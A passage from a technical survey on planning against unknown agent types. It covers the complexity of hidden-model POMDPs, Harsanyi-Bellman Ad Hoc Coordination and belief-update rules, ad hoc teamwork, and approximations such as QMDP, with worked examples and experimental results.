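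The construction as printed has a gap. In the simplest version, the second player always plays an action that identifies the context. The agent sees that action, so it knows the context after one round, and the game is easier than the problem it was meant to represent. Alternating moves avoid this, at least when rewards depend only on what the agent can see. The agent moves first, and the second player then picks the next state using its context's probabilities. The agent learns only the new state, which it would have seen anyway.

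With that repair, computing a best response to a mixture of memoryless policies is at least as hard as solving these contextual problems. Zhu and Lin cite a common conjecture that, over an infinite horizon, these problems are not much easier than general POMDPs, and conclude only that best responses are "possibly even not computable".

### A hidden model that never changes

The answer is better established for games of finite length. Researchers in several fields have studied the problem of an agent that has a list of possible models of its environment but does not know which one is true. They call this problem a hidden-model, multi-model, latent or multi-environment Markov decision process. Each model can represent the game against one type.

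Chadès and colleagues proved that for POMDPs whose hidden part never changes, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any policy has an expected return above a given threshold. Finite-horizon POMDPs in general are also PSPACE-complete, so having a fixed hidden part doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case.

The proof starts from a problem similar to twenty questions, which Conitzer and Sandholm had already shown to be PSPACE-hard. In terms of unknown agents, a stranger is one of several types, and the agent can probe it a limited number of times. The stranger picks each reply at random from a set that depends on its type and the probe. The agent then names a type and receives a reward if it is right or a penalty if it is wrong.

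Suppose there are four types, A to D, and time for two probes. The first probe separates A and B from C and D, the second separates A from the rest, and the third separates C from the rest. If the agent starts with the first and uses the reply to choose between the other two, it always identifies the type. Any pair of probes chosen in advance fails to separate two of the types. With many types and probes, the best next probe may depend on every reply so far, and the number of possible sequences of replies grows exponentially.

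Chadès and colleagues studied a conservation problem in which four experts had given different models of how a population of Gouldian finches, a threatened Australian bird, would respond to management. With only two population states and these four models, a standard exact method took 349 seconds to plan five steps ahead, and a version that used the fact that the state is visible took 107 seconds. In a second problem, with 81 visible states and two models, both exact methods reached four steps, the standard one in 704 seconds and the other in 0.6 seconds. An approximate method for an unlimited horizon did well on this second problem, where its successive value estimates differed by less than 0.001 after 19 seconds. So a problem that is hard in the worst case may still have instances that can be approximated well.

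Simplifying the policy does not make the problem easy either. In *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, Steimle, Kaufman and Denton look for the policy with the best weighted performance across conflicting models of cardiovascular risk, but require it to be no more complex than a policy for a single model. They show that the problem is still NP-hard. Planning for the worst model instead of using a prior does not help. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) report that this worst-case version is also PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon.

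Even if an agent were given an optimal policy, it might not have enough memory to store it. *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes that storing a history-dependent policy takes exponential space.

These theorems are about exact solutions, and approximation may still be feasible. According to *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022), the classic PSPACE-hardness proof for POMDPs rules out only approximations with an exponentially small error. The paper also proves a stronger negative result for POMDPs in general: unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false, even some approximately optimal policies have no reasonably short description. It gives a method whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially, but the method requires each observation to be informative about the hidden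 state. An unknown type does not meet that condition, because the evidence about it is in how the game changes, and a single snapshot looks the same whichever type the agent faces.

All of this assumes the agent knows what each type would do. If it has to learn the types over many games, it may also not have enough data. *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) proves that the number of samples needed can grow at least in proportion to (SA)ᴹ, for S states, A actions and M hidden models. With 10 states and 2 actions, (SA)ᴹ is 8,000 for three models and about 10 trillion for ten.

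### Does undecidability carry over?

Over an unlimited horizon, it does help that the type never changes. The clearest results are for tasks without discounting, such as maximising the probability of eventually reaching a goal. For general POMDPs, no algorithm can approximate the optimal value of such tasks to a chosen accuracy. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) gives an algorithm that can when the hidden model stays fixed and there is a prior over the candidates. Such multi-environment MDPs cover play against a finite set of opponents who randomise and have finite memory, as Raskin (2026) points out in *An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes*.

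The algorithm works because evidence about a fixed model accumulates. An observation that is equally likely under all the remaining models does not change the belief. After enough observations that favour some models over others, at least one model very likely has negligible probability. The algorithm drops that model, which changes the value by at most the model's probability, and repeats the process with the rest. When only one model is left, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. This argument fails for a general POMDP because the hidden state can change, so an agent that was certain of the state may become uncertain again.

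*A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024) shows a similar contrast for goals that the agent must achieve with probability one. For a broad class of long-run goals, whether the agent can do this is undecidable for POMDPs but PSPACE-complete when the hidden model stays fixed.

These results are a good reason not to assume that best responses inherit the undecidability of POMDPs. But Raskin lists the decidability of the exact value as an open question, even when the objective is to reach a goal, and reports that approximating the value is NP-hard even with only two possible models.

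### Easier cases

Some restrictions make exact planning manageable. In a repeated game against memoryless types, the agent's move affects neither what the opponent does later nor what the agent learns, provided the agent always sees the opponent's action. The agent therefore only needs to maximise its expected reward in each round under its current belief.

Removing chance also makes planning easier. Bovy and colleagues note that finite-horizon planning is NP-complete, instead of PSPACE-complete, when both transitions and observations are deterministic. If neither the game nor the types involve chance, a deterministic policy produces only one history against each type. With 20 types, a plan needs to cover at most 20 complete histories, however long the game lasts. Such a plan is short and quick to check, although it may still be hard to find.

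Hoang and Low found a compact exact description of the belief that also works for infinitely many types, such as drivers whose reaction times vary continuously. If each type responds only to the current state, the belief after any history is

$$b(\theta)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\prod_{s,o}\theta(o\mid s)^{\,n(s,o)}$$

where n(s, o) is the number of times the other agent has taken action o in state s. The order of events does not matter. In a game with two states and two actions per player, ten rounds can produce about a billion different records of states and actions, but only 286 different sets of counts. For a game of fixed size, then, the number of beliefs grows only polynomially with the horizon. The growth becomes exponential again when the number of states increases too, as it does in the twenty-questions proof, where every additional probe adds states.

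Hoang and Low also prove that, for any finite number of remaining steps, a finite set of functions represents the optimal value exactly. Each function gives the return of one plan against every possible type, like the lines in the cooperator example. Their exact algorithm builds the set for k + 1 steps from the set for k steps, and the set grows doubly exponentially. They tested the approach on a road junction with 900 states, where the agent's car has three actions and the other car has five. By their formula, the set for two steps could already contain 3⁴⁵⁰¹ functions, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

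Their practical algorithm therefore keeps only the functions that are best at a sample of beliefs the agent might reach. It also approximates each function with a fixed number of parameters and estimates averages over types from a sample drawn from the prior. The running time is polynomial in the sizes of the game and the samples, but this doesn't bound the error, so the designer can't use it to work out how many samples would bring the policy within a given distance of the optimum.

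At the junction, the agent did not know the other driver's acceleration, braking, reaction time or imperfection. Its car lost 1 point per step and 250 for a collision, and earned 50 for getting across. Hoang and Low ran 20 simulations against each of 100 random drivers. Their car did better than both a car that assumed an average driver and a car that used Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's short-sighted method, which learned the driver's behaviour separately in each state. It closed about half the gap between the car that assumed an average driver and a car that knew the driver's parameters in advance. Hoang and Low attribute the remaining gap mainly to the early steps, when their car drove slowly until it had learned enough about the other driver.

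## How does a finite set of types help?

A short list of types makes learning faster, but it does not make planning easy, since the agent in the twenty-questions proof already has one. Suppose an agent and a stranger have two actions each, and the stranger bases every move on the last two rounds. The stranger can then face 16 different situations, and an agent without a list has to estimate what the stranger does in each. Albrecht and Stone point out that fitting a finite automaton to another agent's behaviour is NP-complete, even if an approximate fit is enough. An agent with ten candidate policies only has to find out which of them it is facing. If the candidates are deterministic and each wrong one has an even chance of predicting each move, about one of the nine wrong candidates still fits after three rounds.

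At each step, the agent compares the other agent's latest action with what each type predicted, revises the probability of each type, and plans its next action against all the types, weighted by their probabilities.

### Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination

Albrecht and colleagues describe this method within a stochastic Bayesian game, which adds Harsanyi's lottery to a stochastic game. A player's type determines its payoffs and policy, and some states end the game. In every round, the lottery draws the players' types from a distribution Υ. Υ is "pure" if each player keeps the same type in every round, and "mixed" if types can change between rounds.

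The agent knows everything about this game except the other players' true types and Υ. Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA) substitutes a hypothesised set of types and a belief over them. In the notation used so far, the value of action a after history h, which ends in state s, is

$$E(a\mid h)=\sum_{\theta}b(\theta\mid h)\sum_{o}\theta(o\mid h)\,Q(a,o\mid h)$$

$$Q(a,o\mid h)=R(s,a,o)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a,o)\,\max_{a'}E(a'\mid h,a,o,s')$$

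With several other agents, θ stands for a combination of their types and o for their joint action. The agent plays the action with the highest E and breaks ties at random. The two lines together are the earlier Bellman equation with the whole history written out. HBA recomputes the belief b(θ | h) for every imagined history, so its plans account for what each action would reveal. If the true type is in the set and HBA plans far enough ahead, it needs no separate rule for exploring.

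An earlier version of the algorithm lacks this property. In the formula in *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2014), the belief stays at its present value however far ahead the agent plans. The agent therefore plans as if the opponent's type were redrawn from that belief each round, which is the composite opponent again. In the test for an unconditional cooperator, freezing the belief during planning raises the threshold for defecting from 3.7 per cent to 7/27, or about 26 per cent. The agent still updates its belief between real rounds, but below 26 per cent it never defects, which is the only move that would give it new information.

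Against one opponent, HBA computes one prediction per type for each imagined history, so doubling the number of types roughly doubles the work. The main obstacle is the number of histories, which grows exponentially with the number of rounds the agent looks ahead. Albrecht and colleagues suggest sampling the histories in larger problems.

### Three ways to update the belief

HBA leaves open how the belief should respond to evidence, and Albrecht and colleagues compare three rules. Two of them keep a separate belief about each other agent, proportional to the prior P(θ) times a score L. The product posterior multiplies the probabilities that a type gave to the observed actions, and the sum posterior adds them:

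$$L_{\text{product}}(\theta)=\prod_{k<t}\theta(a_k\mid h_k)\qquad\qquad L_{\text{sum}}(\theta)=\sum_{k<t}\theta(a_k\mid h_k)$$

The correlated posterior keeps one belief over combinations of types. For m other agents, with a_{j,k} the action of agent j at step k, it is

$$b_t(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m)\;\propto\;P(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m)\sum_{k<t}\;\prod_{j=1}^{m}\theta_j(a_{j,k}\mid h_k)$$

The table gives the long-run beliefs of an agent that starts with equal probabilities. The courteous driver yields with probability 0.8, and the alternative type yields with probability 0.2. In the other two cases, one type always plays A, the other always plays B, and nature redraws the types every round.

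| Situation | Product | Sum | Correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One driver, always courteous | Belief in "courteous" approaches 1 | Belief in "courteous" settles at 0.68 | The same as the sum |
| One player, equally likely to be either type each round | Undefined once both actions have appeared | 0.5 for each type, which is correct | The same as the sum |
| Two players who always have opposite types | Undefined | 0.25 for each of four combinations, which is wrong | 0.5 for each of the two combinations that occur |

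The product posterior follows Bayes' rule and suits agents whose types stay fixed. Albrecht and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions eventually become arbitrarily accurate if the set contains the true type and the prior gives every type a positive probability. Their proof extends Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to games with changing states by treating those changes as the moves of an extra player.

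An agent can predict accurately without identifying the type. Suppose that two equally likely types both cooperate while the agent does, and that a defection by the agent triggers permanent defection with probability 0.1 under the first type and 0.5 under the second. If the agent's first defection triggers it, the odds become five to one in favour of the second type. Both types then defect forever, so the agent predicts every later move correctly but learns nothing more about the type. Its belief in the second type stays at about 0.83.

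The product posterior fails when types change. Once the player in the second row has played both A and B, each type has given probability zero to an action that was played, so the formula divides zero by zero. The sum posterior avoids this because a failed prediction adds zero to a type's score instead of multiplying the score by zero.

Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior converges to Υ if the average overlap and the average stochasticity go to zero. The average overlap is the mean probability that the types give to the observed action, counting only rounds in which at least two types could have produced it. The average stochasticity measures how random the types are, from 0 for a deterministic type to 1 for a type that chooses uniformly. If both are zero, only one type could have produced each action, so the sum counts how often each type was drawn. The two driver types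 have an overlap of 0.5 and a stochasticity of 0.4, which is why the sum posterior stays at 0.68 after any number of encounters.

The theorem also requires a uniform prior, although its statement omits this. If nature draws the always-A and always-B types equally often, their sums grow at the same rate, and an agent that initially assigns probability 0.9 to the always-A type will still assign it about 0.9 after a million rounds. The correlated posterior has the same convergence conditions and dependence on the prior. It also takes more memory and computation to maintain, because it needs a probability for every combination of types.

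A strictly Bayesian agent can also handle a player who switches between types by treating the switching as part of one larger type and holding a prior over its probability of switching. Albrecht and colleagues mention this larger type as an alternative to a mixed distribution. This approach keeps Bayes' rule, but the designer has to anticipate the switching.

### Does the prior matter if the agent learns quickly?

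In *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) tested whether a good prior matters to an agent that finds the true type within a few rounds. They used 78 repeated games, which are all the structurally different games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. The players agree on the best outcome in 21 of the games and disagree in the other 57. HBA used the product posterior and always had ten types, including the true one.

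Three programs generated the types:

- One produced leaders, followers and triggers, which all aim for a particular sequence of joint actions. A leader punishes any departure from the sequence, a follower doesn't, and a trigger punishes forever.
- One bred decision trees that respond to the other player's last three moves.
- One bred small neural networks that respond to the last two rounds and can randomise.

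HBA played each game ten times against each of three opponents. One was a randomly generated type, which it played for 100 rounds. The other two were versions of fictitious play, which learns from the agent's past actions, and HBA played these for 10,000 rounds. For the fictitious-play opponents, the researchers left out games in which the opponent had a dominant action, because it would then have ignored what the agent did.

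They compared ten priors. Apart from a uniform prior and one that favoured a random half of the types, they computed all of them from payoffs. Four "value priors" had the form

$$P(\theta)\;\propto\;\psi(\theta)^{10}$$

where ψ(θ) depends on the payoffs expected in the first five rounds if the agent plays a best response to θ. The Utility prior uses the agent's own payoff, the Stackelberg prior the opponent's, the Welfare prior their sum and the Fairness prior their product. The exponent makes these strong opinions. Under the Utility prior, a type worth 20 points to the agent starts with about 18 times the probability of a type worth 15. The remaining four priors came from linear programs that minimised the worst expected loss of an agent that draws a type from the prior and plays a best response to it.

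HBA often identified the true type after 3 to 5 rounds, and in most cases in under 20. Even so, the prior affected its long-run payoff with every kind of type and opponent, and many of the differences were statistically significant. Albrecht and colleagues explain that the prior influences the opening moves, which influence the opponent's later behavior. In the extreme case of the grim trigger, two agents whose priors lie on either side of the 4/9 threshold open differently, and the one that defects can't undo the damage once it has learned the type.

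Planning further ahead sometimes reduced the influence of the prior and sometimes increased it. An agent that plans far enough ahead can find a way to recover from a poor start, if the opponent allows it. But an agent that plans only moderately further may foresee the point where the types begin to behave differently. Agents with different priors may then open differently, even though they would have opened identically under a shallow plan.

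The Utility prior consistently raised the agent's own payoff compared with the uniform prior, and the Stackelberg prior raised the opponent's payoff, total welfare and fairness. The random prior made no consistent difference, so concentrating the prior on fewer types was not enough to produce these effects. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that designers could compute priors automatically. They compare the effect to optimism under uncertainty, because the agent starts by playing as if its opponent were a favorable one and adjusts if that turns out to be wrong.

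However, the uniform prior was correct when the opponent was a randomly generated type hidden among nine others from the same generator. An agent that planned to the end of the game could not have improved its average return by using another prior. Any advantage for the Utility prior in those games must therefore come from the limited planning depth, because a short plan undervalues exploration and the prior's optimism compensates for this. Also, the comparison between priors counts how often each did significantly better than the uniform prior, so a prior can do well in it through frequent but small gains.

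### Where do the types come from?

Albrecht and colleagues list three sources of types. An expert can write them by hand, a program can generate them from the rules of the game, as in the study of priors, or a learning method can extract them from records of past behaviour. They advise against including types that behave almost identically, because they add computation and lead to nearly the same plans.

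Past teammates are a natural source of records in ad hoc teamwork, where an agent must cooperate with new teammates without any prior agreement. *Making Friends on the Fly*, by Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, presents two versions of an algorithm for this called PLASTIC. PLASTIC–Model learns how earlier teammates behaved and plans with those models during the game. PLASTIC–Policy learns a complete policy for playing with each earlier team and then only has to choose among these policies, so it avoids planning in games with too many states.

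Barrett and Stone (2015), in *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains*, applied PLASTIC–Policy to simulated robot soccer. The agent joins an attack of two players against two defenders, or four against five, that has 50 seconds to score. Its possible teammates come from seven programs, including those of six of the top eight teams in a 2013 competition. The agent first practices with each team, learning a policy and recording how the team moves in different situations. When it joins an unfamiliar team, it compares the players' movements with these records and follows the policy it learned for the most similar team.

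Barrett and Stone avoid Bayes' rule here because one wrong prediction can reduce the probability of a similar team to zero. They multiply each team's probability by

$$1-0.1\,\big(1-\Pr(\text{observed action}\mid\text{team})\big)$$

and rescale. A team whose record gave the observed action no chance at all loses only a tenth of its weight relative to a team that predicted it with certainty. The price is slower learning. With the two driver types, it takes 22 consecutive yields to move the belief from 0.5 to 0.8, which Bayes' rule does after one. That is affordable in soccer, where an episode can last 500 simulation steps. The agent also gives up some value by following a single policy at a time, because it never tries an action in order to find out which team it has joined.

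In tests with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a pursuit game and 7 in soccer, Barrett and colleagues found that PLASTIC could detect similarities to earlier teammates and adapt quickly. These tests were harder than the study of priors, where the true type was always on the list. Other developers had written the teammates without ad hoc teamwork in mind, and the researchers did not try to make them resemble the earlier ones. The soccer teams were not a random sample of possible partners, however. Most had done well in the same competition, and one of the seven, agent2d, is code released by the makers of another, Helios. Albrecht and colleagues address the separate question of how wrong a list can be before the agent fails at its task, using a condition called probabilistic bisimulation and a statistical test for wrong types.

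### Types with adjustable parameters

A list of fixed types can mislead an agent even if the true type lies between two of them. Suppose a driver yields half the time, but the agent considers only two types, a "courteous" driver who yields with probability 0.8 and an "aggressive" one who yields with probability 0.2. Each yield multiplies the odds of "courteous" by four, and each refusal divides them by four. Over 100 encounters, the difference between yields and refusals has a standard deviation of 10, and a surplus of 10 yields multiplies the odds by about a million. The agent will usually become very confident in one of the two wrong types, with chance determining which.

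The remedy is a type with an unknown parameter x, such as a yield probability or a reaction time. The agent then holds a joint belief over the type and its parameter:

$$b_t(\theta,x)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,p(x\mid\theta)\prod_{k<t}\theta_x(a_k\mid h_k)$$

Here p(x | θ) is the prior density of the parameter for that type. If every yield probability is equally likely at first, the agent's predicted probability of a yield after y yields and n refusals is (y + 1)/(y + n + 2). For the driver who yields half the time, this prediction is typically within about 0.05 of the true probability after 100 encounters.

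Few models have such a convenient formula. A designer can divide each parameter's range into steps and treat every combination as a separate type, but ten steps for each of the four driver parameters in Hoang and Low's junction make 10,000 types. An agent can also keep only its best estimate of each parameter. This takes little computation, but it discards the uncertainty the agent needs to decide what is worth testing.

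Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, use parameters of this kind to deal with accidents. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, each intended move flips with probability ε, so a player who means to cooperate sometimes defects by mistake. The agent learns how its opponent's intentions respond to the previous round by keeping counts, much like the counts of yields and refusals. If it expects the opponent to intend cooperation with probability p and then sees a defection, the probability that the defection was an accident is

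$$\Pr(\text{meant to cooperate}\mid\text{defected})=\frac{\varepsilon p}{\varepsilon p+(1-\varepsilon)(1-p)}$$

This probability is more than one half only if p exceeds 1 − ε. With 5 per cent noise, the agent attributes a defection to accident only if it was already more than 95 per cent sure that the opponent meant to cooperate. Allowing for noise also ensures that no type on a finite list gives any action zero probability. At the same noise level, a single defection divides the odds of an unconditional cooperator against an unconditional defector by 19, whereas Bayes' rule without noise would rule the cooperator out.

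When two such agents played each other, they both cooperated in about 80 per cent of rounds at 5 per cent noise, 60 per cent at 10 per cent noise, and 25 per cent at 15 per cent noise. Mahadew and Shock attribute the decline to retaliation. Once one agent answers an accidental defection with a deliberate one, its partner is right to see hostile intent, so better inference doesn't prevent further retaliation.

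They also report that, against tit-for-tat, the agent that infers intentions consistently does better than a learner that treats every executed move as intended. Their tuning runs give little support for this. With the settings chosen for the main experiment, the two agents scored 2.78 and 2.77 points per round at 5 per cent noise, and 2.57 each at 10 per cent. Only the agent that inferred intentions was given the noise level, so even a clear advantage would have been hard to attribute to the inference alone.

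A partner may also fail to do something because it can't. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) describes a partner by a list of yes-or-no abilities, such as whether it can pick things up in the kitchen. Twenty abilities define about a million types. Because abilities don't depend on the current task, the agent can use what it has learned about a partner in the next task too.

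With this many types, the agent works by simulation. After each task it draws 500 lists of abilities, plans how a team with each list would have done the task, and keeps the lists whose simulations resemble what happened. In a simulated household, its estimates were almost exact after five tasks. The share of the robot's actions that the partner overruled fell from about 75 per cent to below 30 per cent for a highly capable partner and below 5 per cent for a less capable one.

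The results were weaker in Overcooked, a cooking game with ten abilities and many equally good ways to prepare a dish. After five tasks with simulated partners, the agent was wrong about 18 to 20 per cent of the abilities. It assigned its partner fewer impossible actions, but for two of three kinds of partner the number of corrections hardly fell, because knowing what a partner can do doesn't reveal which workable plan it prefers.

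Tisnikar and colleagues then applied the method to 225 recorded games by 15 people, with each game played under one of three sets of restrictions. People rarely followed the single plan that the agent simulated for each list, and the agent's error rates for the three sets were 0.49, 0.75 and 0.46. Comparing each person with up to 50 varied plans reduced these to 0.29, 0.39 and 0.27, which is much better than the original method but only slightly better than making no inference at all. The sets with error rates of 0.29 and 0.27 each removed three of the ten abilities, so an agent that assumed its partner could do everything would have had an error rate of 0.30 on them.

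## What is lost by planning with a simpler belief model?

A good list of types improves the agent's predictions, but exact planning still has to account for every belief the agent might come to hold. Most practical planners simplify this by having the belief change in a simpler way, or not at all, in the futures they simulate, though they may still update it by Bayes' rule between real moves. Zhu and Lin, in *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, place these shortcuts on a spectrum with the exact solution at one end.

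### Three shortcuts

Write E_b for the average over the types in belief b, the actions o that those types might take, and the states s′ that might follow. The exact Bellman equation is then

$$V(s,b)=\max_a\;\mathbb{E}_b\big[R(s,a,o)+\gamma\,V(s',b^{o})\big]$$

where bᵒ is the belief after the agent has seen o. The shortcuts change only the last term.

Fixed-belief planning keeps today's belief for the rest of the game:

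$$W_b(s)=\max_a\;\mathbb{E}_b\big[R(s,a,o)+\gamma\,W_b(s')\big]$$

This is a best response to the composite opponent, who in effect draws a new type every round. Because it ignores everything the agent will learn, the agent only has to solve one ordinary Markov decision process, though it has to solve a new one each time its real belief changes.

An intermediate method updates the belief for n imagined steps and then freezes it:

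$$V_n(s,b)=\max_a\;\mathbb{E}_b\big[R(s,a,o)+\gamma\,V_{n-1}(s',b^{o})\big],\qquad V_0(s,b)=W_b(s)$$

The simpler model leaves out only what the agent learns after step n. Zhu and Lin prove that each extra step of belief updating multiplies the largest possible error in the estimated value by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, seven extra steps are enough to halve that error. This guarantee covers only the estimated value, so it does not ensure that every extra step improves the agent's actual play.

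QMDP, a method from the POMDP literature, starts from the best response to each type. If V_θ(s) is the value of a best response to type θ from state s, the agent chooses the action that achieves

$$\max_a\;\mathbb{E}_b\big[R(s,a,o)+\gamma\,V_{\theta}(s')\big]$$

The agent could earn V_θ(s′) only if it knew the type from the next step onwards. QMDP therefore accounts for uncertainty at the current move but ignores all later uncertainty. An agent that plans this way assumes it will learn the type whatever it does, so it has no reason to give up reward for information.

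QMDP never underestimates the optimal value, because knowing the type can't hurt the agent. The fixed-belief value can be too high or too low. Suppose the agent wins a prize only if the other player shows heads and then tails, and that player is equally likely to be one who always shows heads or one who always shows tails. The real player never produces this sequence, but the composite opponent does a quarter of the time, so the fixed-belief value is too high.

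With QMDP, the agent can solve its decision processes before the game and then only average their action values during play. However, it needs one process for every combination of types, which means 614,125 processes for three opponents with 85 types each.

### The shortcuts in the test for a cooperator

In the earlier example, the other player is either an unconditional cooperator, with probability q, or a tit-for-tat player. At q = 0.2, the optimal plan is to defect once, wait for the response and adapt, which gives an expected return of 33.08. Fixed-belief planning and QMDP both cooperate forever and earn 30.

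A fixed-belief planner expects 30 from cooperating. If it defects, it expects to face a player who cooperates in the next round with probability 0.2, whatever the past. Its best continuation is to return to cooperation immediately:

$$5+0.9\,(0.2\times 3+0.9\times 30)=29.84$$

The plan contains no branch in which the agent discovers a cooperator and exploits it, so the defection looks like a small loss.

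QMDP averages the value of each first move against the two types:

| First move | Against the cooperator | Against tit-for-tat | Average at q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 48 | 30 | 33.6 |
| Defect | 50 | 29.3 | 33.44 |

The 48 comes from cooperating once and then defecting forever, as if the agent were about to learn that it could. The agent therefore cooperates now and plans to defect in the next round. But both types respond to cooperation in the same way, so the agent starts the next round with the same belief and makes the same decision. In every round it expects a value of 33.6, which it never gets.

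Like the early version of HBA, the fixed-belief planner and QMDP defect only when q exceeds 7/27, or about 0.26. Both value a defection at 2 points against the cooperator and −0.7 against tit-for-tat. Under the fixed-belief planner, the agent goes back to cooperating after it defects, so the calculation includes no later gains. Under QMDP, the agent exploits the cooperator from the next round whether or not it defects now, so the later gains don't favor defecting. The true gain against the cooperator is 18.2 points, because the agent won't identify the cooperator unless it defects.

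The loss is largest just below the threshold, where the exact planner earns 34.2. Above the threshold, at q = 0.3, both shortcut planners defect, see the response, revise their beliefs and earn 34.97, the same as the exact planner. To do this, they must update their beliefs between real rounds. A fixed-belief planner that kept its first plan would alternate between defection and cooperation forever and earn 30.58.

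Updating the belief for one imagined step doesn't help at q = 0.2, because the other player's first move is the same for both types. Updating it for two steps lets the plan account for the other player's response and recovers the full 33.08. The lookahead has to reach an observation that distinguishes the types, and the number of steps this takes depends on the game.

### Thirteen planners on a grid

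Zhu and Lin compared 13 planners in a route-planning task. Each agent on a grid has a destination, and the planner controls one agent without knowing where the others are going. It gets a reward for arriving and a penalty for colliding. Each type it considers for another agent follows a shortest route to a particular empty cell, with a small chance of a random step. The planner initially assigns every type the same probability.

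The games ranged from 2 agents and 930 states to 50 agents and about 4.6 × 10¹⁴⁵ states. The "rational" opponents mostly headed for their own destinations, though some made some random moves or took precautions against collisions. The "malicious" opponents sometimes chased the planner's agent. In self-play, every agent used the same planner.

The table gives average path lengths for six of the planners, with standard deviations in brackets. Shorter is better, and a dash means the planner was infeasible. The first two columns show fixed-belief planners. Full-width search examines every joint move for one or two steps, while Monte Carlo tree search simulates only some of them. Both estimate the value of later positions by sampling destinations for the other agents and computing collision-free routes for all agents.

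| Agents and opponents | Belief never updated | Belief updated after each move | Full-width search | Monte Carlo tree search | Safe agent | Enhanced safe agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, rational | 6.62 (7.85) | 4.76 (2.91) | 4.74 (3.19) | 5.47 (5.24) | 7.33 (8.90) | 4.95 (3.67) |
| 2, malicious | 5.00 (2.84) | 4.96 (2.79) | 5.32 (4.08) | 6.93 (7.53) | 5.18 (3.04) | 5.18 (3.04) |
| 2, self-play | 9.35 (10.62) | 4.96 (2.94) | 5.20 (4.30) | 5.32 (3.86) | 9.96 (10.89) | 5.98 (5.95) |
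| 4, rational | – | – | 8.26 (7.42) | 11.71 (11.47) | 13.53 (15.41) | 8.44 (6.60) |
| 4, malicious | – | – | 13.65 (15.29) | 18.54 (17.71) | 11.43 (10.68) | 11.76 (11.33) |
| 20, rational | – | – | – | 56.04 (52.59) | 73.92 (62.80) | 35.52 (40.65) |
| 20, malicious | – | – | – | 64.02 (57.07) | 40.26 (48.63) | 40.62 (49.03) |
| 50, rational | – | – | – | 119.26 (96.18) | 111.80 (95.58) | 74.60 (78.27) |
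| 50, malicious | – | – | – | 132.87 (104.97) | 79.42 (92.44) | 79.84 (92.48) |

The standard deviations are large because a collision counts as the maximum path length, which is 32 steps on the smallest map and 256 on the largest. The averages are more precise than this spread suggests, since each planner had between 500 and 1,500 runs. On the smallest map, the averages are uncertain by roughly 0.1 to 0.4 steps. The 1.86-step advantage from updating the belief against rational opponents is much larger than this uncertainty, while the difference between 4.76 and 4.74 is smaller.

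Updating made almost no difference against malicious opponents. None of the planner's types chases anyone, so evidence about destinations was of little use. Zhu and Lin report that not updating is sometimes better in this case, but the penalised path lengths hardly support this. The only clear candidate is a pair of planners in the 50-agent game that averaged 182 without updating and 188 with it, and that difference is within the noise.

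The fixed-belief planners became infeasible first as the problems grew. Solving one decision process took 3.4 seconds on the 8-by-8 map and 111 seconds on a 12-by-12 map with two agents, which was manageable once per game but not after every move. With four agents, neither version was feasible. Full-width search was feasible with four agents but not with 20, which have about 10¹⁴ joint actions at each step.

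The safe agents have no such difficulty because they hardly plan. A safe agent considers only moves that cannot lead to a collision, whatever its neighbours do, and takes the one that brings it closest to its destination. This is one-step minimax. A safe agent can wait forever behind another agent that has parked on its route, which explains its poor results against rational opponents. The enhanced safe agent treats a neighbour that has stayed still for long enough as an obstacle and goes around it.

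Against malicious opponents, the safe agents did no better than the fixed-belief planners when there were two agents, but they beat every other planner tested when there were four or more. Their advantage over Monte Carlo tree search was 24 steps with 20 agents and 53 with 50. The tree search had only 30 to 100 simulations per move, so more simulations might narrow the difference. The enhanced safe agent did worse than the ordinary one in self-play, averaging 209 steps with 50 agents compared with 77.

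The experiment shows the loss from never updating the belief better than it shows the loss from ignoring future information. Every type in the planner's list moves toward its destination whatever the planner's agent does, so the agent can learn about the others by watching and has no need to test them. A tit-for-tat player, by contrast, can be identified only after a defection.

The 13 planners also leave out QMDP and the exact POMDP solution, which Zhu and Lin considered too computationally demanding for repeated runs. They compared both with the two fixed-belief planners in a single layout on a 3-by-3 grid with two agents. The exact planner reached its destination in 5 steps, QMDP in 6, and both fixed-belief planners in 7. The exact solution took about two hours to compute, and QMDP took 0.4 seconds. One layout can't establish a general ranking, but it shows that planning for future knowledge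 can matter even when the agent gains that knowledge without extra effort.

### Adding a price for information

Another approach is to keep a simple planner and add an estimate of what the agent would learn from each action. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier proposed two such methods.

The one-step method updates the belief once for each possible outcome of an action, then values the new belief by averaging the action values of the possible models, as QMDP does. In the test for a cooperator, one step is too short, and the threshold for defecting stays at 7/27.

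Their second method assumes that trying an action would reveal its true value. Let Q̄(a) be the average value of action a, as in QMDP. The agent scores the action as

$$\bar Q(a)+\mathbb{E}_b\big[\text{gain}_a(\theta)\big]$$

where the gain is the improvement from switching to a better action if θ turned out to be the truth. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier apply this to uncertainty about the game. They draw several possible games from the belief and solve each against the average of the possible opponents, so the bonus gives no credit for learning about the other player. But the same formula works with types.

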